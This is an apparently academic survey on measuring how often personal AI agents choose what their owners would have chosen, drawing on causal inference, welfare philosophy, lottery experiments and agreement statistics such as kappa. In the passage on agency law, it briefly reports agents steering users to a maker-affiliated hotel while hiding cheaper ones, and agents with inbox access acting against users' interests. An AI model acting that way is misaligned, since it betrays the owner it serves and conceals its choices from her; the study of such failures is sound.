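# Measuring how often personal AI agents choose what their owners would have chosen

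## What is being measured, and why the owner's choice is missing

A personal AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that makes choices for one person and carries them out. It may book a flight, buy groceries, answer a message or haggle over a used bicycle. The person it acts for is its owner (economists and lawyers say "principal"), and the menu is the set of options open to it in a given decision. An obvious way to judge an agent is by its match rate, the share of decisions in which it chooses what its owner would have chosen. Most people have yet to delegate much to AI. Wahba reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) that 54% of adults have used it for some shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. People deciding whether to trust an agent with purchases would presumably like to know its match rate, but they can't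 work it out from a list of what the agent has bought.

In December 2025 Anthropic let agents running its Claude models trade employees' belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. His agent had only an interview of under ten minutes to go on, and he could not step in while it traded. The purchase matched his taste almost perfectly, but it was probably not what he would have bought. Anthropic comments that it "probably isn't a purchase a human would have made twice". This can't be confirmed, because he never shopped the same listings himself, so there is no purchase of his to compare with the agent's.

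### The missing choice

Statisticians know this difficulty from medicine and education. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes a model, developed largely by Donald Rubin, in which every unit has two potential responses, one to the treatment and one to the control. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, we can observe the child's test score at the end, but never the score that a year on the standard programme would have produced. Holland calls the impossibility of observing both responses for the same unit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

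For each delegated decision *d*, A(*d*) is the option the agent picks and H(*d*) is the option the owner would have picked. The match rate is the fraction of decisions for which A(*d*) = H(*d*). Delegating a decision produces A(*d*) but leaves H(*d*) unobserved.

Randomisation, the usual statistical remedy, does not work for a match rate. When units are randomly assigned to treatment or control, the difference between the two group averages estimates the average effect, even though nobody has observed the effect on any one unit. But suppose that an owner takes a morning flight on half the trips she books herself, and that her agent books a morning flight on half the trips she hands over. The agent may be choosing mornings on exactly the trips where she would, which gives a match rate of 100%, or on exactly those where she would not, which gives a match rate of zero. The two sets of bookings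 would look the same in either case. Telling the cases apart requires both the owner's and the agent's choices on the same decision.

Researchers can observe both outcomes more easily in delegation than in arithmetic teaching, because an agent can pick a flight without buying it. If the owner then makes a real choice, and neither learns the other's pick in advance, A(*d*) and H(*d*) both exist for the same decision. An owner's choice that the researcher keeps from the agent is a held-out choice. However, the owner has to do the work that delegation should have saved, and may choose more or less carefully for a researcher than at home.

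Collecting more records of the agent's behaviour does not show what the owner would have chosen. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) models an agent whose choices mix two sets of preferences, the owner's and its own. With at least four options, an analyst who sees only the agent's choices can generally recover both sets and measure how far apart they are. But the analyst cannot tell which set is the owner's, because swapping the two labels and their weights yields the same data.

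An agent's choice can also differ from its owner's because the two are choosing from different options. *Choice via AI* (2026) models an AI that may misread the menu from which its owner wants to choose. If the owner wants a Friday flight and the agent has also searched Thursday, their disagreement may not reflect different preferences.

### Three readings of "would have chosen"

So far, H(*d*) has stood for a single choice, which is too simple. Suppose the owner has a two o'clock meeting in Chicago on Friday and asks her agent for a flight that morning. If she booked it herself, she would spend five minutes on her usual airline's site and take the 7:30 for $340. The agent searches every carrier and also finds a 6:10 for $210 and a 9:45 for $290. If she saw the whole list, she would take the 6:10, because she nearly always takes the lowest price. If she had an evening to think about it, she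 would remember that she was little use by the afternoon after her last two early starts, and she would pay the extra $80 for the 9:45.

The 7:30 is her unaided choice, made with her own information and effort. The 6:10 is her informed choice, made with everything the agent found. The 9:45 is her reflective choice. An agent that books the 6:10 matches only her informed choice. Whoever designs the test decides which of the three is the right answer, perhaps without noticing, by choosing what to show her: an empty search box, the agent's full list, or the full list and a second chance the next day. More data about the owner would not settle which one is right.

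The informed choice must take into account both what the agent found and what the owner already knows. For example, the employee with two snowboards knew he already had one, but his agent apparently didn't.

Philosophers of welfare make similar distinctions. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, separates the preferences people happen to have from those they can form on accurate information and considered judgement. Ideal preferences are those people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, which is far more than an evening's thought about a flight provides. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A would cure him, but he asks for B because he believes it is better. His actual preference is for B and his informed preference is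 for A, though Harsanyi grants that the informed preference is a theoretical construct that no one can observe directly. People can also act against their considered judgement when they aren't missing any facts. Harsanyi gives the example of a drug addict who has decided, after careful thought, to break the habit. The addict seldom finds the willpower when the urge comes, so an agent that copied his purchases would keep buying the drug.

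One objection to moving so far from what people actually do is that the more an imagined chooser knows and the better it reasons, the less its choices have to do with the person it stands for. Fumagalli replies that information and consistency come in degrees, so a theory can require accurate facts about the options without assuming a perfectly rational inner self. He describes a procedure from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that counts option A as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available. An owner who picks the 6:10 departure from a list sorted by price and the 9:45 from a list sorted by departure time would then have no determinate preference between them, unless one of the picks rested on a demonstrable mistake. This conclusion is milder than the claim, from the debate about patients who cannot decide for themselves, that there may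 be no fact about what someone would have chosen.

The reflective reading is already in use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, has a scale for the risk that an AI acts on a user's behalf in ways that do not express the user's "authentic values". The scale relies on the messages between the user and the AI, which may reveal little about what the user would think a week later.

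### Matching, endorsement and interests

Matching is only one thing an owner might want. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six goals for an AI system: to follow a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (those their actual choices imply), informed preferences, interests, or values. For measuring a personal agent, these reduce to three targets. The agent can make the choice its owner would have made, as interpreted under one of the goals above. It can make a choice the owner endorses, meaning she approves after learning what the agent did. Or it can make the choice that serves her best, regardless of what she would have picked or approved.

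Endorsement is the easiest of these standards to meet. The traveller might approve any of the three flights if she hears only that the agent has booked a seat that gets her to the meeting, so an approval rate will tend to be higher than a match rate on the same decisions. Endorsement also depends on what the owner finds out. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) imagine a travel agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its maker and doesn't mention cheaper, better-reviewed ones. They point out that owners may never see the options an agent passed over. A guest who liked the room would endorse the booking even though she had paid more than she needed to.

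Ron's case shows that matching an owner's choice can differ from serving his interests. An agent that orders medicine B does what Ron would have done, and he would approve, but he would stay ill. Gabriel gives more general reasons for distrusting revealed preferences as a goal. People prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance or addiction, for example, and they may have learned to want little because they have had little. Measuring whether an agent serves its owner's interests raises a different problem. The researcher needs a standard from outside the owner's choices, such as the price paid or the patient's recovery, and has to defend it.

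Agency law emphasises the principal's interests but limits how an agent may pursue them. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of this law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and stay within its actual authority. A human travel agent who books a better flight than the client authorised has acted loyally but exceeded that authority. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) notes that a person who hands over a refund dispute gives the agent authority to bind her, private information and a stake in the result. Yet software owes no such duties, because the law treats it as an instrument of the person using it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want legislation to put a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and deploy agents. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that agents with access to a user's inbox and profile can act against the user's interest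 even when their prompt tells them to serve it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects preference matching as a definition of alignment. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things and a poor final target. That seems right in Ron's case. For flights and groceries, the match rate is still quite useful, because an owner's choice is evidence of what they value. But the argument rules out treating every mismatch as an error.

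### When an agent should depart from its owner's pick

An agent that always made the owner's unaided choice would save her time but bring her no other benefit. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that whether it is rational to delegate a decision depends on three properties of the delegate: the accuracy of its beliefs, the alignment of its values with the owner's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options it has access to.

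One of Herrmann and colleagues' examples shows how poor alignment can outweigh better accuracy. Alice may open a box or leave it shut. The box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and she gets that amount if she opens it and nothing otherwise. The average is 2, so she always opens it when she decides for herself. Before deciding for her, Bob looks into a different box and learns one value that hers does not contain. If Bob wanted what Alice wants, he would open her box except when the two remaining values were −5 and 3, and her average would rise to 14/6, about 2.33. But in the example, Bob values an opened box at 4 more than Alice does half the time, and at 3 less the other half. Over the twelve equally likely cases, her average is 23/12, about 1.92, which is less than the 2 she would get by keeping the decision.

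Alice's own choice is always to open. The Bob who shares her values and the Bob who does not each open in two thirds of the cases, so both match her choice 67% of the time. Yet one of them leaves her better off than she would be alone, while the other leaves her worse off.

Reach can justify delegation even when the delegate is no more accurate than the owner. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open any box whose average is not negative. Alice can reach three boxes, with averages of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can reach those and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. Alice makes 0.67 per box and Bob makes 1.9, so she could pay him a fee smaller than the difference and still gain. The flight agent is in Bob's position because the 6:10 and the 9:45 were not on the page that the owner would have looked at. Reach can also hurt if it leads the delegate to face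 worse decisions than the owner would have faced.

These gains do not justify delegating everything. When Alice and Bob share values, it is rational for her to delegate every possible decision to him only if she has what the paper calls total trust: whenever she learns that Bob expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. When their values may differ, delegating every decision also requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational with much less. The proofs assume that both parties hold coherent probabilities and maximise expected utility, which neither people nor language models reliably do, so the results are more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast.

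Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, reach a compatible result for orders. When a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's underlying preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that carries out the literal order. It does worse when its model of the person is wrong, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, call a poor decision attributable to using AI a counterfactual miss, and a good one a counterfactual hit. Misses may harm the people who deployed the system far more than hits benefit them, which gives those people their own reason to keep an agent close to its owner's habits, even where departing from them would give better results on average.

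### The kinds of evidence

Each way of estimating the missing choice rests on assumptions, several of which Holland names. Experiments with held-out choices come nearest to observing both the owner's choice and the agent's. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries without knowing that their choices would be used to score an AI's predictions. Such scores need a baseline, which is the match rate an agent can reach while knowing nothing about the particular owner, and a measure of retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. Stated preferences (what owners say they want, in words, ratings or instructions) and replayed purchases assume that what held earlier still holds, which Holland calls temporal stability. Studies of surrogates, the people who decide for patients who cannot, test how well one person's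 choice can substitute for another's. Digital twins, language models that receive data about one real person and answer in that person's place, raise the same question. Studies with invented owners avoid it because they involve no real owner. An owner's endorsement afterwards is reliable evidence of a match only if hearing what the agent did leaves the owner's preference unchanged. Revealed-preference tests check whether an agent's choices are consistent with preferences its owner could hold. Audits pick decisions at random from an agent's daily work and have the owner make them too, without seeing what the agent chose, so that a small sample can represent all the unchecked decisions.

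## Experiments in which owners also choose for themselves

In a held-out experiment, the owner first gives the agent something to work from, such as a written instruction or a record of earlier choices. The agent then decides a set of new cases, and the owner decides the same cases without seeing its answers. This supplies her own choices, which are missing when only the agent decides. The match rate is evidence of how often the agent chooses what she would have chosen, not of whether she endorses its choices or whether they serve her interests.

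The owner should not know that her choices will be used to score the agent. If she has just written that she avoids risk, she may keep avoiding it to look consistent or to help her agent do well. Her choices would then fit her instruction better than her ordinary behaviour does, and the match rate would be too high.

The owner also needs a reason to take both choosing and instructing seriously. If only her own choices earned money, she could write the instruction carelessly, and if only the agent's choices did, she could make her own carelessly. In the lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang addressed this by picking at random which answer would determine the payment. They had four sets of 13 answers for each participant: her own, those of an agent that had seen her past choices, those of an agent that had read her written instruction,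 and those of whichever agent she had asked to act for her. A computer drew one set, then one of the 13 problems in it, and played out the lottery chosen there for real money. Any of the 52 answers could decide her bonus, so being careless at any stage could reduce it.

### Past choices against written instructions

The experiment ran online in early 2026 with adults in the United States. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with figures such as the average payment and the best and worst outcomes on the screen. They then spent at least a minute writing, in their own words, how an agent should choose for them, and could look back at their choices as they wrote. Later they made their own choices in 13 new pairs. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the earlier choices and another received the written instruction, and both predicted the new choices. Of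 the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang dropped six whose instructions conveyed nothing about their preferences and 23 who had pasted text into the instruction box, which left 267.

The agent given the past choices matched 74% of the new ones, the agent given the instruction matched 71%, and an agent given no information about the person matched 65%. Thirteen past choices therefore raised the match rate by 9 percentage points over no information and by 3 points over the instruction. The 3-point advantage is small, but too consistent across people to attribute to chance (p < 0.001).

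| Type of problem | Number | Agent with past choices | Agent with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 5 | 69% | 66% |
| Behavioural | 6 | 70% | 66% |
| All | 13 | 74% | 71% |

In the easy problems, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment. The hard problems had smaller differences in average payment and more outcomes to weigh. The behavioural problems tested for known departures from standard economic theory. On the eleven problems that weren't easy, the agents matched roughly 70% and 66% of choices, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

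Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's first 13 choices. The model represents the person's attitude to risk with a single number *r*, values a payment of *x* dollars at x^(1−r)/(1−r), and allows for random slips. It matched 75% of the new choices, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 74% matched by the agent, a frontier language model. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from people who would not repeat their own answers, which requires a separate correction.

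An agent that saw a person's answers to two hard or two behavioural problems matched her choices about as often as one that read her prompt. Seeing answers to two easy problems raised the match rate only from 65% to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers easy problems the same way, so the answers reveal little about any one person.

The instructions seem to have fallen short because of what people wrote in them. Ellis and Huang had Claude write an instruction from the same 13 choices, following the directions given to participants, and an agent that read it matched 73% of the owners' choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters against 239 for the human ones, and emphasised "expected" and "value" where people wrote "highest" and "chance". A written instruction can therefore contain the relevant information, but it is less clear whether the participants could have written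 one like Claude's, since Claude was summarising a list of choices and they were trying to describe themselves. The gap between the two agents tended to be smaller when the human instruction resembled Claude's, but the resemblance accounts for only about 1% of the variation in that gap.

Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 hardly changed the main results. GPT's match rate was 71% with its own summaries of people's choices, no better than with human instructions, and 74% with Claude's summaries. The quality of the summary apparently mattered more than which model used it.

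In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied skill at instructing agents separately from taste. Participants wrote buyer's and seller's playbooks for agents that haggled over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide, and participants earned more if their agents took a larger share. Everyone had the same goal and could rehearse the negotiation as often as they liked before submitting, but the outcomes still differed widely. Numerical representations of the playbooks' wording accounted for 63% of the variation and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%, while a better model made little difference. The experiment gives no match rate, because no owner faced the same negotiation as her agent. But it suggests that an agent can get its owner a poor result because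 of how she writes her instructions, even when what she wants is simple.

The easy and hard problems in the lottery experiment's second set mostly repeated those in the first with larger stakes or slightly different numbers. This favours past choices as a guide, because the agent often had the owner's answer to nearly the same question. Such close repetition may occur in weekly grocery orders but is rare in holiday bookings.

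### Owners whose choices break the standard theory

Both agents did worst with people whose choices depart from expected utility theory in ways that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. For example, a person might choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. The second choice divides every chance of winning in the first by four. If she takes the certain $30, the theory implies that $30 is worth more to her than 0.8 times the value of $40. Dividing both sides by four doesn't change which is larger, so she should also prefer the 25% chance of $30. Many people who take the certain $30 then choose the 20% chance of $40. A related test removes an identical chance of the same prize from both lotteries, which also shouldn't change anyone's preference under the theory.

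In the first 13 problems, each participant had four chances to reverse herself like this, in either direction. A quarter of participants never did, and 23% did so three or four times. Among people with no reversals, the two agents performed about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a match rate 4.1 percentage points lower for the agent given the instruction and 2.6 points lower for the agent given the past choices. On these estimates, for an owner with four reversals, the match rate would be about 61% for the agent given her instruction and 68% for the agent given her past choices.

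Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to describe. An owner who fits expected utility theory needs to convey only how much different sums are worth to her. Others also need to convey how they weigh probabilities, which their choices reflect but few would know how to put in writing. Inconsistency could be another explanation, since someone who answered at random would show two of the four reversals on average and no agent could match her well. But inconsistency should make her past choices a poor guide too, so it doesn't explain why agents' accuracy falls more when they rely on instructions than when they rely on past choices.

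The random payment rule is also less reliable for people with Allais-type preferences. It gives people a reason to answer truthfully if they treat each choice as though it were the only one. People who follow expected utility theory will do this, but people with Allais-type preferences may not.

### When instructions and past choices disagree

An agent in everyday use will usually have both an instruction and a record of its owner's past choices. In the lottery experiment, the two led Claude to different predictions in 25% of cases. When Ellis and Huang supplied both, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. Each problem had only two options, so exactly one prediction was right in every conflict. Predictions from past choices were three percentage points more accurate overall, so they must have been right in about 14 of every 25 conflicts.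 Claude therefore followed the slightly less accurate source more often. Ellis and Huang link the difference between the models to how Anthropic and OpenAI train them, but they did not test this.

Words had a stronger influence in a study of promises. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 people playing a repeated game against AI agents. Both players gained from cooperating, but either could gain more by defecting while the other cooperated, and they could chat before each round. Eight language models later tried to predict what each person had done. Their score was the probability of rating cooperation as more likely in a random round where the person cooperated than in one where the person defected, with 0.5 equal to chance. The models scored 0.80 with earlier decisions alone, 0.70 with conversation alone, and 0.79 with both.

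In rounds where players announced their move, adding the conversation raised the models' accuracy only from 73% to 74%. Accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when players kept their word, but fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it. When players announced a move they had not yet made in that game, the models predicted an average 69% chance that they would keep their word, but the players did so 40% of the time.

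These players were talking to an opponent and had a motive to mislead, but an owner instructing her own agent has no such motive. The finding probably applies better to an agent that learns about its owner by reading her email, because much of what people write in email is meant to persuade someone else.

### Owners' beliefs about which agent matches them

Before the second set of lotteries, participants chose which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that then matched them better, which is not significantly more than half (p = 0.133). Most participants (82%) chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who chose the agent given their instruction expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who chose the agent given their past choices correctly expected it to do better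 but greatly overestimated the difference.

The scoring may explain some of this. Each agent faced only 13 problems, so a single disagreement changes its match rate by almost eight points, while the two agents differed by three points on average. Some participants probably favored the agent that would have matched them better over hundreds of decisions, even though it matched them less often on these 13. The same caution applies to the finding that past choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for the rest.

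People also tend to overestimate how close an AI's choices are to their own. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had participants make choices in nine problems about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, then paid them for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's choice. Participants' predictions also tracked their own choices, although GPT-4o had no information about their tastes. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict more accurately.

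He and colleagues use a simple model to show why this matters for delegation. The agent always does what suits the average person, and an owner's ideal choice lies a distance θ from that. If she delegates, her loss is θ². If she wrongly believes that the agent shares a fraction ρ of her peculiarity, she expects a loss of only (1 − ρ)²θ². With ρ at one half, she expects a quarter of the true loss, so she delegates decisions that she would do better to make herself. Owners with very unusual tastes avoid this mistake because even the loss they expect is large enough to keep them from delegating. In a related version of the model, a better aligned agent can leave an owner worse off because she responds by delegating too much.

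### From lotteries to purchases, messages and calendars

Lotteries suit a held-out experiment unusually well. Each pair has few attributes, and the researcher can afford to pay out the result. The owner also sees every option, so her unaided and informed choices are the same. Everyday decisions have fewer of these advantages.

Phone permissions offer the closest comparison. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people to describe their privacy preferences and then to allow or deny apps' requests for data such as their location or contacts. GPT-4o decided the same requests. Across 14,682 decisions, it agreed with the individual user 66.5% of the time without the description and 70.4% with it, a gain close to that from written instructions in the lottery experiment. The description's effect on agreement ranged from a 55-point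 rise for one user to a 33-point drop for another. Some of the users with the largest drops had described themselves as strict but allowed many requests, or had described themselves as permissive but denied many.

When Groschupp and colleagues added eight of a user's own decisions to her description, agreement did not improve. So a handful of choices won't help everywhere, although this is compatible with the lottery result, where choices replaced the instruction. The decisions in the study were hypothetical. As a partial check, some participants reported permissions they had actually granted on their phones, and in 77% of these cases they had allowed the same request in the study.

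When an agent chooses purchases from a short menu, its accuracy depends a lot on how it uses the record of its owner's past choices. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used seven sets of choices about things such as trains, cars, beer and credit cards, six from surveys and one from real trips in London. They held back three choices per person and revealed the others one at a time. A language model that read the revealed choices and predicted the rest directly was up to 18 points less accurate than a method that combined a language model with statistics, and was never significantly better.

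In the combined method, the language model first estimates the person's trade-offs, such as what a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30 francs, each extra minute of travel counts as much as an extra half franc on the fare. The method adds up such terms to give each option *j* a value V(*j*), and predicts that the person will choose it with probability exp(V(*j*)) divided by the sum of exp(V) over the whole menu. It then updates the estimates after each choice the person makes. On most of the datasets, initial estimates made without any information about the individual helped almost as much as personal ones, so most of the initial benefit came from knowing about commuters or beer drinkers in general.

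Exact matches are very rare when people and agents choose from an open catalogue. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, had 40 people shop on Amazon for items such as a monitor or a hiking jacket, using its assistant, Rufus. They then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a profile of each person and the same tasks. The agent chose the same product as the person in 1.3% of cases. They agreed far more often on whether to buy at all, but this is weak evidence that the agent can predict that decision, because every participant had found something to buy.

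The 1.3% match rate depends partly on what counts as the same choice. One participant chose a 27-inch 4K monitor made by LG, and the participant's agent chose an MSI monitor of the same size and resolution. A researcher who counted these as a match would report a higher rate, but would need to justify ignoring the brand. The agents had also seen only survey answers and a profile, with no purchase history, and nobody paid for anything. The 1.3% and the 74% for lotteries can't be compared directly as measures of the same ability, because guessing alone would match the owner's choice 50% of the time on a menu of two and almost never in a catalogue of thousands.

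Agents may also weigh the same attributes differently from their owners. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares 17 models with 30 people choosing between pairs of products. Ratings, prices and nudges often moved the models' choices three to ten times as much as they moved people's, and a higher rating shifted one model's choices by 81 points. An agent like that would choose the best-rated kettle even for an owner who distrusts reviews. However, the study tested 2025 models and compared them with people as a group, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with its owner's history would choose differently from that owner.

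*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect AI agents to choose less well for their owners as the number of relevant attributes grows. In the model, a person is a point with *k* coordinates, and her AI clone is the same point with a random error in each coordinate. A dating platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to hers. As *k* grows, the platform's pick becomes no better on average than a stranger drawn at random, however many candidates it searches, and meeting two people in person gives a better expected match. Liang suggests that buying a home through an AI system has the same structure. But the model keeps the true differences between people within a fixed distance while each new attribute adds error, so the errors eventually outweigh the differences. An owner who cares mostly about price and location may be easier to represent than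 the model implies.

Over a series of choices, an agent can match its owner more often by choosing with less variety than she does, a problem that single lotteries cannot reveal. Suppose an owner watches a comedy on seven evenings out of ten and a documentary on the others, in no predictable order. An agent that always picks a comedy matches her 70% of the time, while one that mixes the two at random in her own proportions matches her only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agent that maximised the match rate would therefore never pick a documentary. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, observed a narrowing of this kind when 348 people picked films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Agents with a summary of each person's ChatGPT history chose a less varied collection than the person had.

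The available experiments on messages concern decisions around the writing more than the text itself. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which they would rather have an AI draft. A rule based on people's stated priorities correctly predicted 57.7% of 750 choices, and a rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.2%. The ordering agrees with the lottery result, but the margins are small. People ranked urgency first, although it had no detectable effect on their choices. They ranked effort, which had the largest effect, almost as high.

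An owner may also write differently to different people. In the game that Zhang and colleagues studied, people cooperated in 71% of rounds with an agent designed to be agreeable and 55% with one designed to be extraverted. The models predicted 65% and 63%, a much smaller difference. An agent that answers email in its owner's name could similarly match her general manner but be too warm with one correspondent and too cold with another.

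There is even less evidence about calendar decisions. *PEARL* (2026) tests whether agents can learn, over a simulated year, which of several clashing appointments to accept, but the users are synthetic, so the correct answers come from rules that the researchers specified. A test with real owners would be easy to design, because a clash between two meetings offers only two options, as a pair of lotteries does. The owner would settle a sample of real clashes before seeing what her agent proposed.

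## Scoring agreement against common choices and people's own inconsistency

To interpret how often an agent's choices match its owner's, we need to know what it could score without knowing her and what it could score if it knew her as well as possible. Suppose an agent settles 85% of its owner's calendar clashes the way she does. That would be impressive if other people with the same appointments split evenly between them, but it would mean little if 85% of people would make her choices, such as putting a hospital appointment before a team lunch. A score of 100% may not be the right target either, because she might settle the same clash differently next month.

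### Agreement expected by chance

A match rate can be very high even when the person predicting the choices knows almost nothing about the person making them. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients who had come to a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than a stroke. Each patient named a companion, usually a spouse or another relative, who might have to decide for them. The patient chose what to do in four imaginary strokes while the companion was out of the room, and the companion then answered the same questions. In the first scenario, the choice was between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and no treatment. Patient and companion gave the same answer in 192 of the 200 pairs, or 96%.

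But almost everyone wanted the drug. The patient and companion both chose it in 191 pairs and both refused it in one. Only the patient refused it in four pairs, and only the companion refused it in another four. Since 195 of the 200 patients accepted the drug, a doctor who treated everyone would have matched 97.5% of patients, slightly more than the 96% the companions matched.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two people would reach if each kept their own overall share of yeses but answered without regard to the other:

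κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Patients and companions each accepted the drug 97.5% of the time. They would both accept by chance in 0.975 × 0.975 of pairs and both refuse in 0.025 × 0.025, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

In the other three scenarios, the alternatives to the drug were a procedure to remove the clot, an ordinary clinical trial, and an adaptive trial, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The last column below shows how many patients gave the less common answer and how many of those patients' companions also gave it.

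| Drug or... | Companion matched patient | Most common answer would match | Expected by chance | Kappa | Less common answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 95% | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| Clot removal | 87% | 90.5% | 86% | 0.07 | 2 of 19 |
| Ordinary trial | 74% | 78.5% | 71% | 0.11 | 9 of 43 |
| Adaptive trial | 49% | 58% | 50% | −0.02 | 41 of 84 |

In every scenario, predicting the most common answer for every patient would have matched more patients than their companions did. The comparison slightly favours the common answer, because that answer comes from the same patients whose choices it predicts. It may also understate how well the companions could predict, because they heard the questions in the same words as the patients and some may have said what they would want for themselves. Still, the companions were fairly sure that the patients had given the same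 answers, with average ratings between 7.5 and 8.4 out of 10.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates the agreement they found. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if two people almost never differ. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, computes chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yeses. For the first scenario, this chance agreement is about 5% and AC1 is 0.96.

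Kappa seems the better guide for judging a personal agent. The rule of treating everyone uses no knowledge of any patient, and its kappa would be zero, but its AC1 would be 0.97. Kappa's weakness in this scenario is that it depends on five refusals. If one more companion had matched a refusal, kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.35. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes simulations in which chance corrections also diverge when one answer is very common, and it warns against universal labels such as "good" or "poor" agreement.

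Kappa also works only if the answers mean the same thing in every case, such as accepting or refusing a drug. If an agent chooses between two flights on Monday and two hotels on Tuesday, how often the owner picks "option A" overall is meaningless. In that situation, it is simpler to find the most common choice from each menu and measure how much more often the agent's choice matches the owner's than the most common choice does.

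### From random guesses to demographic predictions

Random choice is the easiest baseline to beat. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised) used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which tracks American attitudes. Random answers matched a person's own 35% of the time. Always giving the most common answer matched 59.3% of the time, 24 points more, without using any information about the individual. The 65% that an uninformed agent reached in *Should I State or Should I Show?* is a similar baseline.

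How often the most common answer matches people's choices depends on whose answers are used to find it. Park and colleagues used those of the same 1,052 people whose answers they were predicting. On the 132 questions where they could compare the two, the most common answers in the 2022 national survey matched only 56.3% of these people's answers. A developer who has never seen the test owners' choices would have to rely on outside data like this survey.

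A stronger baseline predicts answers from demographics such as age, sex, education and politics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, built a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. They filled it in from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half, so nobody's answer helped to predict itself. The table matched 58.9% of answers to ten General Social Survey questions, and a logistic regression on the same characteristics matched 62.2%.

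Four language models were given the same characteristics and asked to answer as the person would. The best model only tied with the table. In data on people's values from 63 countries, the table matched 38.8% of answers and the models matched between 17% and 28%.

Chen and colleagues found that the models' answers exaggerated how much demographics matter. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' answers about gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken these, but the larger models in the test exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. A demographic baseline created by prompting a language model may therefore be too easy to beat.

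An agent with its owner's purchase history should also match her choices more often than a rule that always picks her most frequent past choice. If she bought the same coffee in 18 of her last 20 orders, a standing order for that coffee would have matched 90% of them.

### What digital twins gain from personal data

Studies of digital twins test how much extensive data about one person helps a language model predict that person's responses. Their scores are relevant to whether an agent would choose what its owner would have chosen, although most of the responses are survey answers or hypothetical decisions.

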